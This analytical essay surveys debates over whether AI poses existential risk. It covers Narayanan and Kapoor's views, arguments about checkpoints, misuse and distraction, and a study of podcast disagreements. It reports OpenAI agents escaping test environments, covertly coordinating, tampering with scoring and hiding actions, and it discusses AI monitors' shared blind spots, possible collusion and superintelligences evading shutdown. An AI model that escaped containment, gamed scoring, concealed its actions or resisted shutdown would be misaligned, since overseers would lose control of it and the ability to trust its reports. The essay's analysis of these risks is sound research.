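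Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do. They think market forces will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. That seems too hopeful given the ten firms that all got rid of their reviewers, but they also expect regulation to help where market forces fall short. Steamboat owners, meatpackers and airlines once competed at the expense of safety, until regulators made companies bear the costs of accidents.

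Scott Alexander disputes much of this in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He denies that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control would be enough without alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a later critique by oliviahelens, adds that even if AI's effects are gradual, it doesn't follow that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. That is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor had largely accepted it. In a guide to their essay, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, they say that their economic and safety arguments are mostly separate and that readers can consistently accept one without the other. On safety, they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

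Kapoor and Narayanan have since become more worried. In May 2026 they acknowledged in their newsletter, which shares the name *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, that attackers don't have to wait for the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. After the Hugging Face incident, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers build and test a system. They also wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

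Their mistake about testing damages the original argument most, because slow adoption can't protect anyone from agents that escape before their developer releases them. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that known methods of control would have prevented the incident, and that OpenAI was at fault for not using them. But they no longer treat control as easy. They say that keeping more capable agents under control will take new research, better tools and changes in how companies run themselves, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can then keep pace.

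They also call for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the failures that get through, which includes stronger defences for critical infrastructure, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) takes a similar view. Written by longtime critics of apocalyptic claims about the environment who disclaim any expertise in AI, it argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, and that the remedies are less sweeping.

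Resilience is much less useful against a permanent loss of control than against disasters that a society can survive. Some policies that promote resilience could even make such a loss more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available so that no single company or government has too much power, but they admit that open-source AI could help unleash an uncontrolled superintelligence, if one is possible.

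They accept this partly because they consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Barring intervention, whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. They argue that nuclear war is different because no observation could tell us now whether it will happen. This distinction is a good reason to fund research, but it doesn't justify delaying preparation. If astronomers couldn't have taken more measurements, a 2% chance of an impact would have deserved as much preparation as a 2% chance of an equally destructive war. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control also leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis.

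### Using AI systems to check AI systems

In the 2019 debate, LeCun suggested that if a machine escaped human control, people could build another whose only purpose was to destroy it. He expected the specialized machine to win if both had the same computing resources, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent human. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler and more reliable AI systems could supervise more capable ones. They also note that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do, as Google has done by adding language models to its automated tests of open-source software.

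Several imperfect checks can provide a lot of protection if they fail independently. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, at least 5% get past, about fifty times as many. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot wouldn't bring that below 5%. Systems trained on similar data by similar methods are likely to share some blind spots.

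The monitors might also cooperate with the system they are supposed to watch. OpenAI placed its agents in separate test environments and expected them to work independently. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026), they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared what they learned. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others tried to hide part of what they were doing. These agents weren't monitoring one another, so the incident doesn't show that AI monitors would collude, only that AI systems may not stay independent just because their developers intended them to.

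An optimist could answer that developers should use monitors from different companies, block communication between them, and rely on some checks that involve no AI. Narayanan and Kapoor put many of their defences outside the AI system. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and suppliers of genetic material can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These checks are less likely to share a model's flaws.

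Whether friendly AI systems would be enough depends on the threat. In some fields, attacking may be much easier than defending, and a friendly system can't recall a virus that is already spreading. LeCun's specialist would also need resources comparable to the other machine's, and might not have them if that machine got a head start. In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible, but not certain, that AI agents would shift the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers.

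### Predictions about what AI cannot do

Some optimists also predicted that AI would stay limited in ways that it hasn't. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents. By May 2026, they and three colleagues saw mounting evidence that agents could work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

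Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's other predictions are still in dispute. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because humans are already close to the best possible performance. In *ai is not normal technology*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, oliviahelens maintains that both predictions have failed or soon will. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test fairly, because researchers cannot ethically persuade people to do themselves serious harm. In one experiment, a model tried to talk people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor are unimpressed by it because people often give to charity willingly.

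Part of their case for control depends on these predictions. They argue that control is much easier if AI systems are not meaningfully more capable than people using AI, and especially if AI never becomes superhumanly persuasive. Human supervisors would be hard to rely on if the system could talk them into anything. They concede that in chess, a human working with a computer can hardly do better than follow its advice. If most important tasks turn out to be like chess, human supervisors will have much less to contribute.

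Other arguments for control don't depend on any such limit. Even if AI became far more capable than it is today, LeCun and Pinker could still be right that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and organisations could still adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. They don't expect AI that improves itself to become a superintelligence, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the time an experiment takes or a regulator's refusal. In *At a glance*, they list among their most important essays one from August 2026 arguing that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That claim could soon be out of date, but their argument about outside obstacles doesn't depend on it.

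### Checkpoints for intervention

Perhaps the simplest reply to the fear of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is Pinker's: "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice that a machine was trying to wipe them out, and turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues combine these and similar remarks into what they call the checkpoints for intervention argument. Its premises are that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if its development passed several checkpoints, and that people could intervene at any of them. It concludes that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints:

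- whether to build a superintelligence at all;
- whether to give up control of the resources it needs to exist and function;
- whether to develop a fully automated economy;
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological warfare;
- whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat.

The checkpoints about resources and the economy come from a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema* by Blake Richards and three co-authors. They argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to preserve humanity. It could do without people only if the economy were fully automated, which is a long way off.

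Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint more promising than the other four, which they place after superintelligence has been built. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and gain access to weapons by hacking. Like Aguirre, they also expect it could prevent a shutdown by copying itself or becoming indispensable.

The verdict of Swoboda and colleagues depends on the machine being far better than humans even at persuasion and planning. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and would expect later interventions to work better. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, governments can also decide how far to automate weapons and the economy, and can refuse to connect them to AI at all. Such limits might not stop a machine as capable as Swoboda and colleagues describe, but they could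 make a takeover by a weaker one much harder. A machine's dependence on people offers less protection than Richards and his co-authors suggest, because needing people to run its power stations gives it a reason to keep them alive but not to obey them.

The checkpoint before superintelligence would work only if people recognised that they were about to build something dangerous and then agreed not to build it, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they would do either. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and the tools researchers use to look inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, no leading company joined. Swoboda and colleagues see little reason to expect more restraint once more money is at stake.

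By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all begun calling for slower development, according to The Indian Express. This is some evidence that companies will not always resist restraint, though a company gives up much less by asking everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone.

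## The view that the danger lies in people

Every checkpoint at which humanity might stop a dangerous AI is a human decision, and many people conclude that humans are the real danger. They may mean any of four things:

- AI is a tool, and only the people who make and use it do harm.
- People are more likely to cause a catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI than AI systems are by acting alone.
- The gravest threat is that AI will concentrate power in a few companies or governments.
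- Talk of rogue machines draws attention away from the harm that AI already does and from the companies behind it.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A person who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a plague doesn't have to think that AI is only a tool, and a critic of the companies may find every kind of AI catastrophe far-fetched. Only the claim that AI is only a tool implies that an AI system can't be a source of danger in its own right.

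### AI as a tool

Researcher Dominik Schlienger argues in the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do* that a computer is to the brain what a hammer is to the hand. He says a machine can't think independently, because people wrote every line of its software and because code, like language, has meaning only as part of human practices. He calls blaming AI for its harms a "cop-out from collective responsibility" that suits whoever profits from AI. Bryson and Kime's *Just an Artifact* similarly argues that the threats from AI are the same in kind as those from factories, advertising and weapons.

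This is plausible as an account of blame, since a machine doesn't seem to deserve any. But a system might do something nobody wanted even if it can't think. A guard dog that bites the postman isn't morally responsible, and its owner may well be, but the owner still needs to know whether the dog bites. The hammer is also a poor comparison for an AI agent, because an agent may keep working while its user is asleep. And his point about software doesn't extend to neural networks, whose behaviour people don't write line by line.

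Some writers who deny that AI can "go rogue" are mainly objecting to the word. In *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), Anika Collier Navaroli describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. She also cites Associated Press advice that journalists should explain what a system does and who built it instead of writing as if it had thoughts and wishes. That is good advice for journalists, but changing how we describe a system's behaviour doesn't remove the need for safeguards, just as a parent who wanted the child offline would still need a better password.

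A technology law scholar goes further in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026), arguing that only humans go rogue. The scholar says that developers who don't specify what software may do shouldn't be surprised when it tries every available way of reaching its goal. The title refers to a 1983 film in which a teenager starts what he takes to be a video game on a military computer that can launch nuclear missiles. The scholar intends the argument as a criticism of AI companies, but the behavior it describes is very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. They would agree that the companies are at fault. They disagree with the scholar over whether anyone knows how to specify adequate limits for a very capable system, which the comparison with a hammer doesn't help settle.

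### Deliberate misuse

In a 2025 article in *AI & Society*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that misuse is the likelier cause of catastrophe. One good reason to believe this is that some people already want to do enormous harm, whereas anyone who expects an AI takeover has to explain how a machine would come to have harmful aims. Misuse also requires less capable AI, since a system that is good at one dangerous task may be enough.

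Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which researchers got an AI system used to look for medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. The system had no plans and no general intelligence. Language models might similarly give would-be attackers expert knowledge about pathogens, and making genetic material keeps getting cheaper, so more people could attempt an attack. To turn a design into a weapon, however, somebody still has to make the substance, keep it stable and spread it, and AI may help much less with those steps.

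Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) points out that solving alignment would not remove this danger, because an aligned system does what its user wants, and the user may want a war. The paper treats war as perhaps the most concerning kind of misuse, but it also counts reckless deployment, which makes the category much larger. *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence* (2024) uses the word just as broadly. Its examples include lawyers who relied too heavily on ChatGPT and a Dutch tax authority whose algorithm wrongly accused thousands of parents of welfare fraud, though nobody there intended to harm innocent families. If misuse includes overconfidence and bad software, it covers nearly everything that goes wrong with AI, so it will naturally be likelier than a takeover. Comparing the two is informative only if misuse means deliberate harm.

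Whether people or AI itself poses the greater danger also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. An engineered virus might kill millions of people but leave survivors who could prevent the next attack, while a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe would kill everyone. So someone could think, without contradiction, that misuse is more likely to cause a catastrophe and that AI acting alone is more likely to cause extinction.

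AI could also cause deaths by accident, even if nobody intends them and the machine has no aim of its own. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and his co-authors imagine a military that builds AI into an automatic nuclear strike system, which then behaves unexpectedly. They think this is more likely with a flawed and not very intelligent system than with a superintelligent one.

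Many pessimists would accept most of this. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the arguments of speakers on both sides of the debate into chains of reasoning, three pessimists argue that AI would let malevolent people do harm on the scale of a civilisation. Others worry about political leaders who don't understand AI, or about military robots. The numbers are small, but they show that fear of misuse is often part of the case for pessimism rather than an alternative to it.

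### Power in a few hands

A column in ITWeb, a South African technology news site, suggests that the gravest existential threat may come from leaders whose ambition exceeds their judgement, in countries whose democratic institutions are too weak to hold them to account. The column barely explains how AI would lead to this, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument about states suggests one way it could happen. If AI systems replaced the people who might refuse a ruler's orders, a small group could govern without anyone else's cooperation.

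Whether this counts as an existential risk depends on the definition. Swoboda and colleagues use the term mainly for human extinction, which would exclude it. Bales (2025) follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a permanent and dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition seems better here, because under a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, a few people would still control AI, but everyone else would lose most of what they fear losing to machines.

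This threat is in one way the opposite of misalignment, because it comes from AI systems that obey. An army of AI systems perfectly aligned with its commander would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Better alignment therefore makes a takeover by AI less likely but could make one by a dictator easier, unless developers also build systems that refuse such orders. Developers would then have to decide which orders a system should refuse, which would give them considerable power.

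Protecting against concentrated power can also conflict with protecting against misuse. If governments allow only three licensed companies to run the most capable systems, terrorists will find it harder to get hold of one, but the three companies will be very powerful. If anyone can download the systems, power is spread more widely, but terrorists can download them too. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer wide availability, partly because it spreads power. To reduce both dangers, a government would have to do something other than widen or narrow access, such as having independent auditors inspect the licensed companies or forbidding the police and army to automate certain decisions.

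An ITWeb column warns of a more immediate problem, regulatory capture, in which regulators end up serving the industry they are supposed to scrutinise. A company may benefit without writing the rules, simply by influencing which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. The column compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which worked to weaken public health measures, and with a large fossil fuel producer whose public statements contradicted its own climate projections. It adds that presenting AI as unstoppable is good for business, because questions about cost and accountability then sound like resistance to progress.

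### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of existential risk as a diversion by the same people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told an interviewer in 2024 that AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity and that the idea took the focus away from more important matters. Such critics are more concerned about problems such as biased systems, misinformation, surveillance and the loss of privacy.

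The quarrel is partly between two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had thought the two names meant more or less the same thing until he discovered that the communities "despise each other". Aaronson compared them to the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Schneier (2023), in *AI Risks*, describes the public debate as a set of battles between factions, some worried about the far future, some about chatbots and fake videos, and some about revenue.

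Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' case as the distraction argument, which has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their legislation on future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today. For each effect, they then ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

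- **Investment.** Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT could explain both the money and the fear, and some of the money could pay for work on present harms.
- **Executives.** They are prominent in policy discussions, but executives in other industries are too, and they have usually played risks down. The best-known public statement on extinction from AI also has signatories from universities, politics and charities.
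- **Companies' framing.** When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety concerns, which suggests a company that wanted less talk of risk of any kind.
- **Politicians.** In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The Biden administration's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

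They also cite Erich Grunewald, who found in 2023 that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown as fear of extinction spread, judging by internet searches and the funding of organisations in the field. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing offensive material from training data might reduce bias but do nothing to prevent a takeover.

The test rightly puts the burden of proof on people who claim that one discussion has damaged another. But most of the evidence consists of single examples, and some is out of date. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which does cover loss of control. More importantly, attention to present harms can rise even if talk of extinction distracts from them. Suppose a newspaper goes from 10 articles a month about AI to 100, and from 8 about present harms to 20. Its coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but their share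 of the total has fallen from 80% to 20%. To know whether talk of extinction was a distraction, we would need to know how many articles on present harms the newspaper would have published without it, and search trends don't show that. If it would have published 40, the talk was a distraction, and if it would have published 15, the talk helped.

The critics' best answer is that people have a finite pool of worry for future concerns, an idea that Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, take from the psychologist Elke Weber. Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, makes a better story than a slowly warming climate, so people may worry too much about murderous AI and too little about the climate. Agar and Vilaça are concerned with climate change, but if they are right, fear of murderous AI should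 also draw attention away from biased welfare algorithms. This is a possible mechanism, and it does not show how much worry AI has displaced. The argument is most convincing where the resource is fixed, such as a parliament's time or a newspaper's front page, and less convincing for research, because a government can hire a second team.

Hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026 prompted new criticism. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, thinks the main AI story that summer should have been the companies' uncertain finances. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, says OpenAI itself encouraged people to see its models as the main actors, as though the company had created a superpower. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes bold predictions about AI partly to opportunism, but also to vague theory and the field's many unknowns.

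Companies have motives both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, made much the same complaint about speculation as Gebru, a critic of the industry. According to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive blamed rogue agents for his company's breach, while Anthropic blamed human error for similar ones. A company's choice of words is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous its systems are. Fear of AI also does not always help the companies. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

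Both sides might support many of the same rules. Richards and his co-authors argue that work on surveillance, manipulation and military AI would also reduce longer-term risks, and Swoboda and colleagues say something similar about regulating current harms. The more this is true, the less it matters which risk legislators are responding to.

### The argument from human frailty

Other critics accept that AI might be very dangerous but think that ordinary human failings would be to blame. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, for instance, has spoken of the "natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues turn remarks like this into the argument from human frailty. Frailty here covers limited knowledge and poor reasoning as well as vices such as recklessness and selfishness, and organisations can be frail as well as individuals. It can affect how people design AI systems, how they use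 them and how they regulate them. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. People have good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway, whether or not AI threatens their existence.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios that involve AGI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.
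6. Therefore there is little need to do so.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Swoboda and colleagues doubt premise 5, because people could work on human failings and takeover scenarios at the same time, and might need to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also doubt premise 1, because several groups of researchers might each do something sensible, without knowing about the others, and together produce something dangerous.

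A defender could answer that failing to coordinate is also a human frailty, as is delegating research to AI systems without enough care or combining two discoveries without thinking about the result. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this reply has some merit, but it leads to their main objection. If every proposed counterexample turns out to be a case of frailty once we trace the decisions back far enough, then premise 1 is true of any harm that any technology could do, including harm from bridges, aspirin and nuclear reactors. It then doesn't explain what makes AI dangerous or support any advice more specific than to stop making mistakes.

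To get more useful advice, we have to specify which human mistakes create the danger. Suppose an AI system behaves well in every test and then copies itself to computers its developers can't reach. The developers' weakness was that they couldn't tell what the system was aiming at. To fix that, somebody would have to work out how training produces aims and how to detect hidden ones, but according to the argument's conclusion, we hardly need that research. The argument therefore either gives no guidance or, in cases like this one, gives guidance that contradicts its conclusion.

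Premise 2 is also weak because a necessary condition is not always a good place to intervene. A house can't burn down without oxygen, but nobody prevents fires by removing the oxygen from houses. Some human failings may be almost as hard to remove. For example, nobody has found a way to stop experts from being wrong, and Swoboda and colleagues observe that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much about the danger from AI that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

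As Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge, the argument is right that people can reduce many serious risks from AI by dealing with familiar failings such as haste and carelessness. People can start doing this without a theory of superintelligence.

### Whether misuse replaces the risk from autonomous systems

Even if misuse is the larger risk, the risk of AI acting alone remains, though people often say we should worry about misuse instead. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, autonomous AI has a 2% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (0.96 × 0.98), or about 5.9%. If governments prevented all misuse, the 2% chance from autonomous AI would remain.

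The larger risk shouldn't automatically get the most money either. Suppose a given sum could either cut the risk from misuse by a tenth, from 4% to 3.6%, or halve the risk from autonomous AI, from 2% to 1%. It would do more good spent on the smaller risk. So even if Huemer is right that misuse is more likely, we would also need to know how much the money could reduce each risk before deciding that misuse should come first.

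Misuse and loss of control probably aren't independent risks, because misuse could make loss of control more likely. Someone might deliberately release an agent that then escapes everyone's control, or a government that fears an enemy's AI weapons might deploy its own before testing them. But a smaller disaster caused by criminals could make loss of control less likely if it frightened governments into restricting AI before anyone built a superintelligence.

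### Two true descriptions of one event

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face against the wishes of the people running the test, but human decisions also caused the incident. People at OpenAI chose the task, built the test environment and left a way out of it, and The Indian Express adds that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) therefore goes too far when it reports that no humans were involved. Higgins (2026) goes too far in the other direction in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, which denies that AI can take independent actions.

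Most events have several causes, and removing any one of them may be enough to prevent the event. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests. In 10% of them the staff have left a gap in the test environment, and in 5% the agent looks for a way out. If these are independent, and an agent that looks for a gap always finds it, the company should expect 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 escapes. Halving either the number of gaps or the number of attempts would halve the expected number of escapes. Each escape is due to both human carelessness and the agent's behaviour, so it makes no sense to divide the escapes between the two causes.

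What the company should do depends on whether the gaps or the agents' behavior is easier to change. Closing gaps is probably easier at first, since security engineers know a good deal about it and nobody knows how to train an agent that never looks for a way out. But suppose the next generation of agents looks for one in half of all tests. There would then be 50 escapes, and the staff would have to reduce the gaps from 10% of tests to 1% to get back to five. More capable agents might also find gaps that the staff don't know about. At some point, changing how the agents behave could become more effective, even though people still build every environment and still deserve the blame for its faults.

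Holding the companies responsible is therefore consistent with fearing what they are building. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful word that hides important issues, and also reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down. A critic interviewed in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* blames both the decision to let agents loose and the agents themselves, which can't reliably understand an instruction such as not to steal credentials.

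Some remedies work against only one of these dangers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions kill switches for rogue agents and nine measures from the research organisation RAND, including tighter controls, for people who want to make bioweapons. A kill switch is little use against a criminal running a stolen copy of the model, and checking customers' identities does not stop an agent from escaping the developer's own laboratory. Other remedies help with both dangers, such as good computer security, which makes it harder for thieves to break in and for agents to escape. The independent testing and incident reporting that ITWeb recommends could reveal whether a model would help a poisoner or ignore instructions, and so could giving staff the power to challenge an unsafe launch.

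## Where optimists and pessimists really disagree

Most people on both sides of the AI debate think human extinction would be terrible, so they may disagree mainly about what will happen. It matters whether they disagree about predictions or values, because evidence can test forecasts and claims about causes but can't resolve a conflict of values. Researchers have tried to find out which kind of disagreement this is by analysing interviews, getting opponents to work together and surveying experts.

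### The reasons that podcast guests give

*Why They Disagree*, by the business-school researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, analyses interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose host often talks to guests about AI for two or three hours. The paper's September 2026 version covers all but two of the first 493 episodes, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026.

They used language models to extract each guest's reasoning. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did every step separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and made the final decision. The models summarised what a guest had said about AI's effects and risks, identified the guest's conclusions, and listed the premises behind each one. They sorted the premises into five kinds:

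- factual premises, about how things are or have been;
- forecasts, about what will happen;
- causal premises, about what leads to what;
- evaluative premises, about what is good or bad;
- definitional premises, about what a word covers.

They also filled in premises that a guest had relied on without stating. About three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one of these.

The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, and Koçak and colleagues dropped 40 in which the same person had reached both. They then used the models to check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in each remaining pair. For the 82% classified as inconsistent, they used the models to look for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as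 a root if it didn't depend on any other clash.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 39% |
| Evaluative | 11% | 17% |
| Definitional | 4% | 5% |

The two columns differ because guests state many facts that the other side doesn't dispute, and make relatively few forecasts but often disagree about them. Causal premises and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the roots. In the debate about AI companions, by contrast, about 30% of the roots are evaluative, because people disagree about whether a relationship with a machine is worth having even if it makes someone less lonely.

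### LeCun and Yampolskiy compared

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy appeared on the podcast separately, in episodes 416 and 431. LeCun concluded that people can manage catastrophic risks from AI through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that controlling a superintelligence is effectively an unsolvable problem in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models found seven clashes between their arguments, three of them roots:

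- **A forecast.** LeCun expects engineers to build systems about as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep learning, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people.
- **A causal premise.** LeCun thinks that good AI systems could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks that an existential failure would leave no second chance to do so.
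- **A factual premise.** LeCun says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy's reply is again that there would be no second chance.

In the models' analyses, the other four disagreements follow from the one about gradual progress. One of the four is whether AI safety is more like improving a jet engine or building a perpetual motion machine.

This is a useful way to compare two long interviews, but some of the coding is debatable. The causal and factual roots both depend on whether people could recover from a failure, so they may be one root. The factual root is also more about whether history is a good guide to an unrecoverable disaster than about history itself. Agreeing on gradual progress probably wouldn't settle the other four clashes. Yampolskiy could accept that AI will improve slowly and still argue that no test can prove a self-modifying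 system safe.

The two conclusions are also closer than they look, because a risk can be small even if nobody can guarantee safety. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much safety to demand.

A second comparison pairs the investor Marc Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Andreessen argues that predictions of AI catastrophe are untestable and self-contradictory. Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which a system finds security flaws, reaches a less closely monitored computer and improves itself there. The models classified one root of the disagreement as factual and the other as causal. But Koçak and colleagues observe that part of the disagreement is about what should count as evidence, and acknowledge that their five categories don't separate this from ordinary disagreements about the world.

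### Design against emergence

Koçak and colleagues also had the models group each side's arguments by causal story. This produced 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones, which the researchers themselves sorted under five questions. The table gives the most common story on each side, with the number of chains of reasoning that used it.

| Question | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly could AI gain decisive capabilities? | There is no credible path to superintelligence soon (10) | Technology outruns human control (11) |
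| Can people engineer an AI system's motives and keep control of it? | AI didn't evolve, so it has no drive to threaten people (6) | A misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans (14) |
| Is the danger human misuse or autonomous AI? | AI is a tool, and the danger comes from its users (8) | AI lets a few people control everyone else (7) |
| Will advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it? | It will help to solve other existential threats (6) | It will make humans obsolete (7) |
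| Is precaution premature or overdue? | Other catastrophic threats deserve attention first (5) | Complacency and denial delay safety work (6) |

They summarise the whole debate as design versus emergence. On the design view, AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does. On the emergence view, AI is the product of a process, and its capabilities and failures go beyond what its makers can foresee. If a system starts to avoid being shut down, someone who holds the design view will see a fault that engineers can find and remove, while someone who holds the emergence view will worry about other faults that nobody has thought to look for.

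Both views are partly right about current AI, since developers choose how to train a model but don't specify everything it learns to do. The useful question is how much control their choices give them, and the answer may change as methods improve.

The contrast between design and emergence doesn't fit every argument. An optimist who thinks superintelligence is centuries away needn't have a view about design. In four optimistic chains, a truly intelligent system would weigh many goals and reason about ethics, which is a hopeful version of emergence. In one pessimistic chain, whether an AI system wants to preserve itself depends on how people design it. The contrast is the researchers' own reading of the catalogue, and it describes the argument about control better than those about timing or priorities.

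### What the catalogue shows about misuse

Optimists and pessimists overlap on misuse more than their labels suggest. In eight of the optimistic chains, speakers treat AI as a tool. In another four, they say the real danger is AI's effect on existing problems such as fraud, bias and inequality. These speakers may be very worried about AI, and count as optimists only because they doubt it will threaten human existence by acting on its own. For example, the roboticist Sergey Levine said that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable. The models classified this conclusion as both optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety and reliability of AI systems.

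The pessimists have 16 chains under the same question, and nearly half are about governments or companies using AI to dominate people. One of the others is about developers who publish a powerful model before anyone has aligned it, where human recklessness and the system's behaviour would both contribute to the harm. Both groups think people might do terrible things with AI, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to worry less about autonomous systems or an additional danger that makes those systems worse.

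### How far to trust the analysis

All of this evidence comes from one podcast, whose guests are not a representative sample of experts. The 12,761 root disagreements also come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so their number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions, and causal disagreements still made up 6 to 17 percentage points more of the roots than the share of causal premises would predict.

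Two doctoral students checked whether the models had faithfully extracted 200 chains of reasoning from summaries, and accepted 196 without reservation. Language models had also written the summaries. The check is good evidence about the extraction, but much weaker evidence about the later step, in which the models classified the disagreements by type and decided which were root disagreements.

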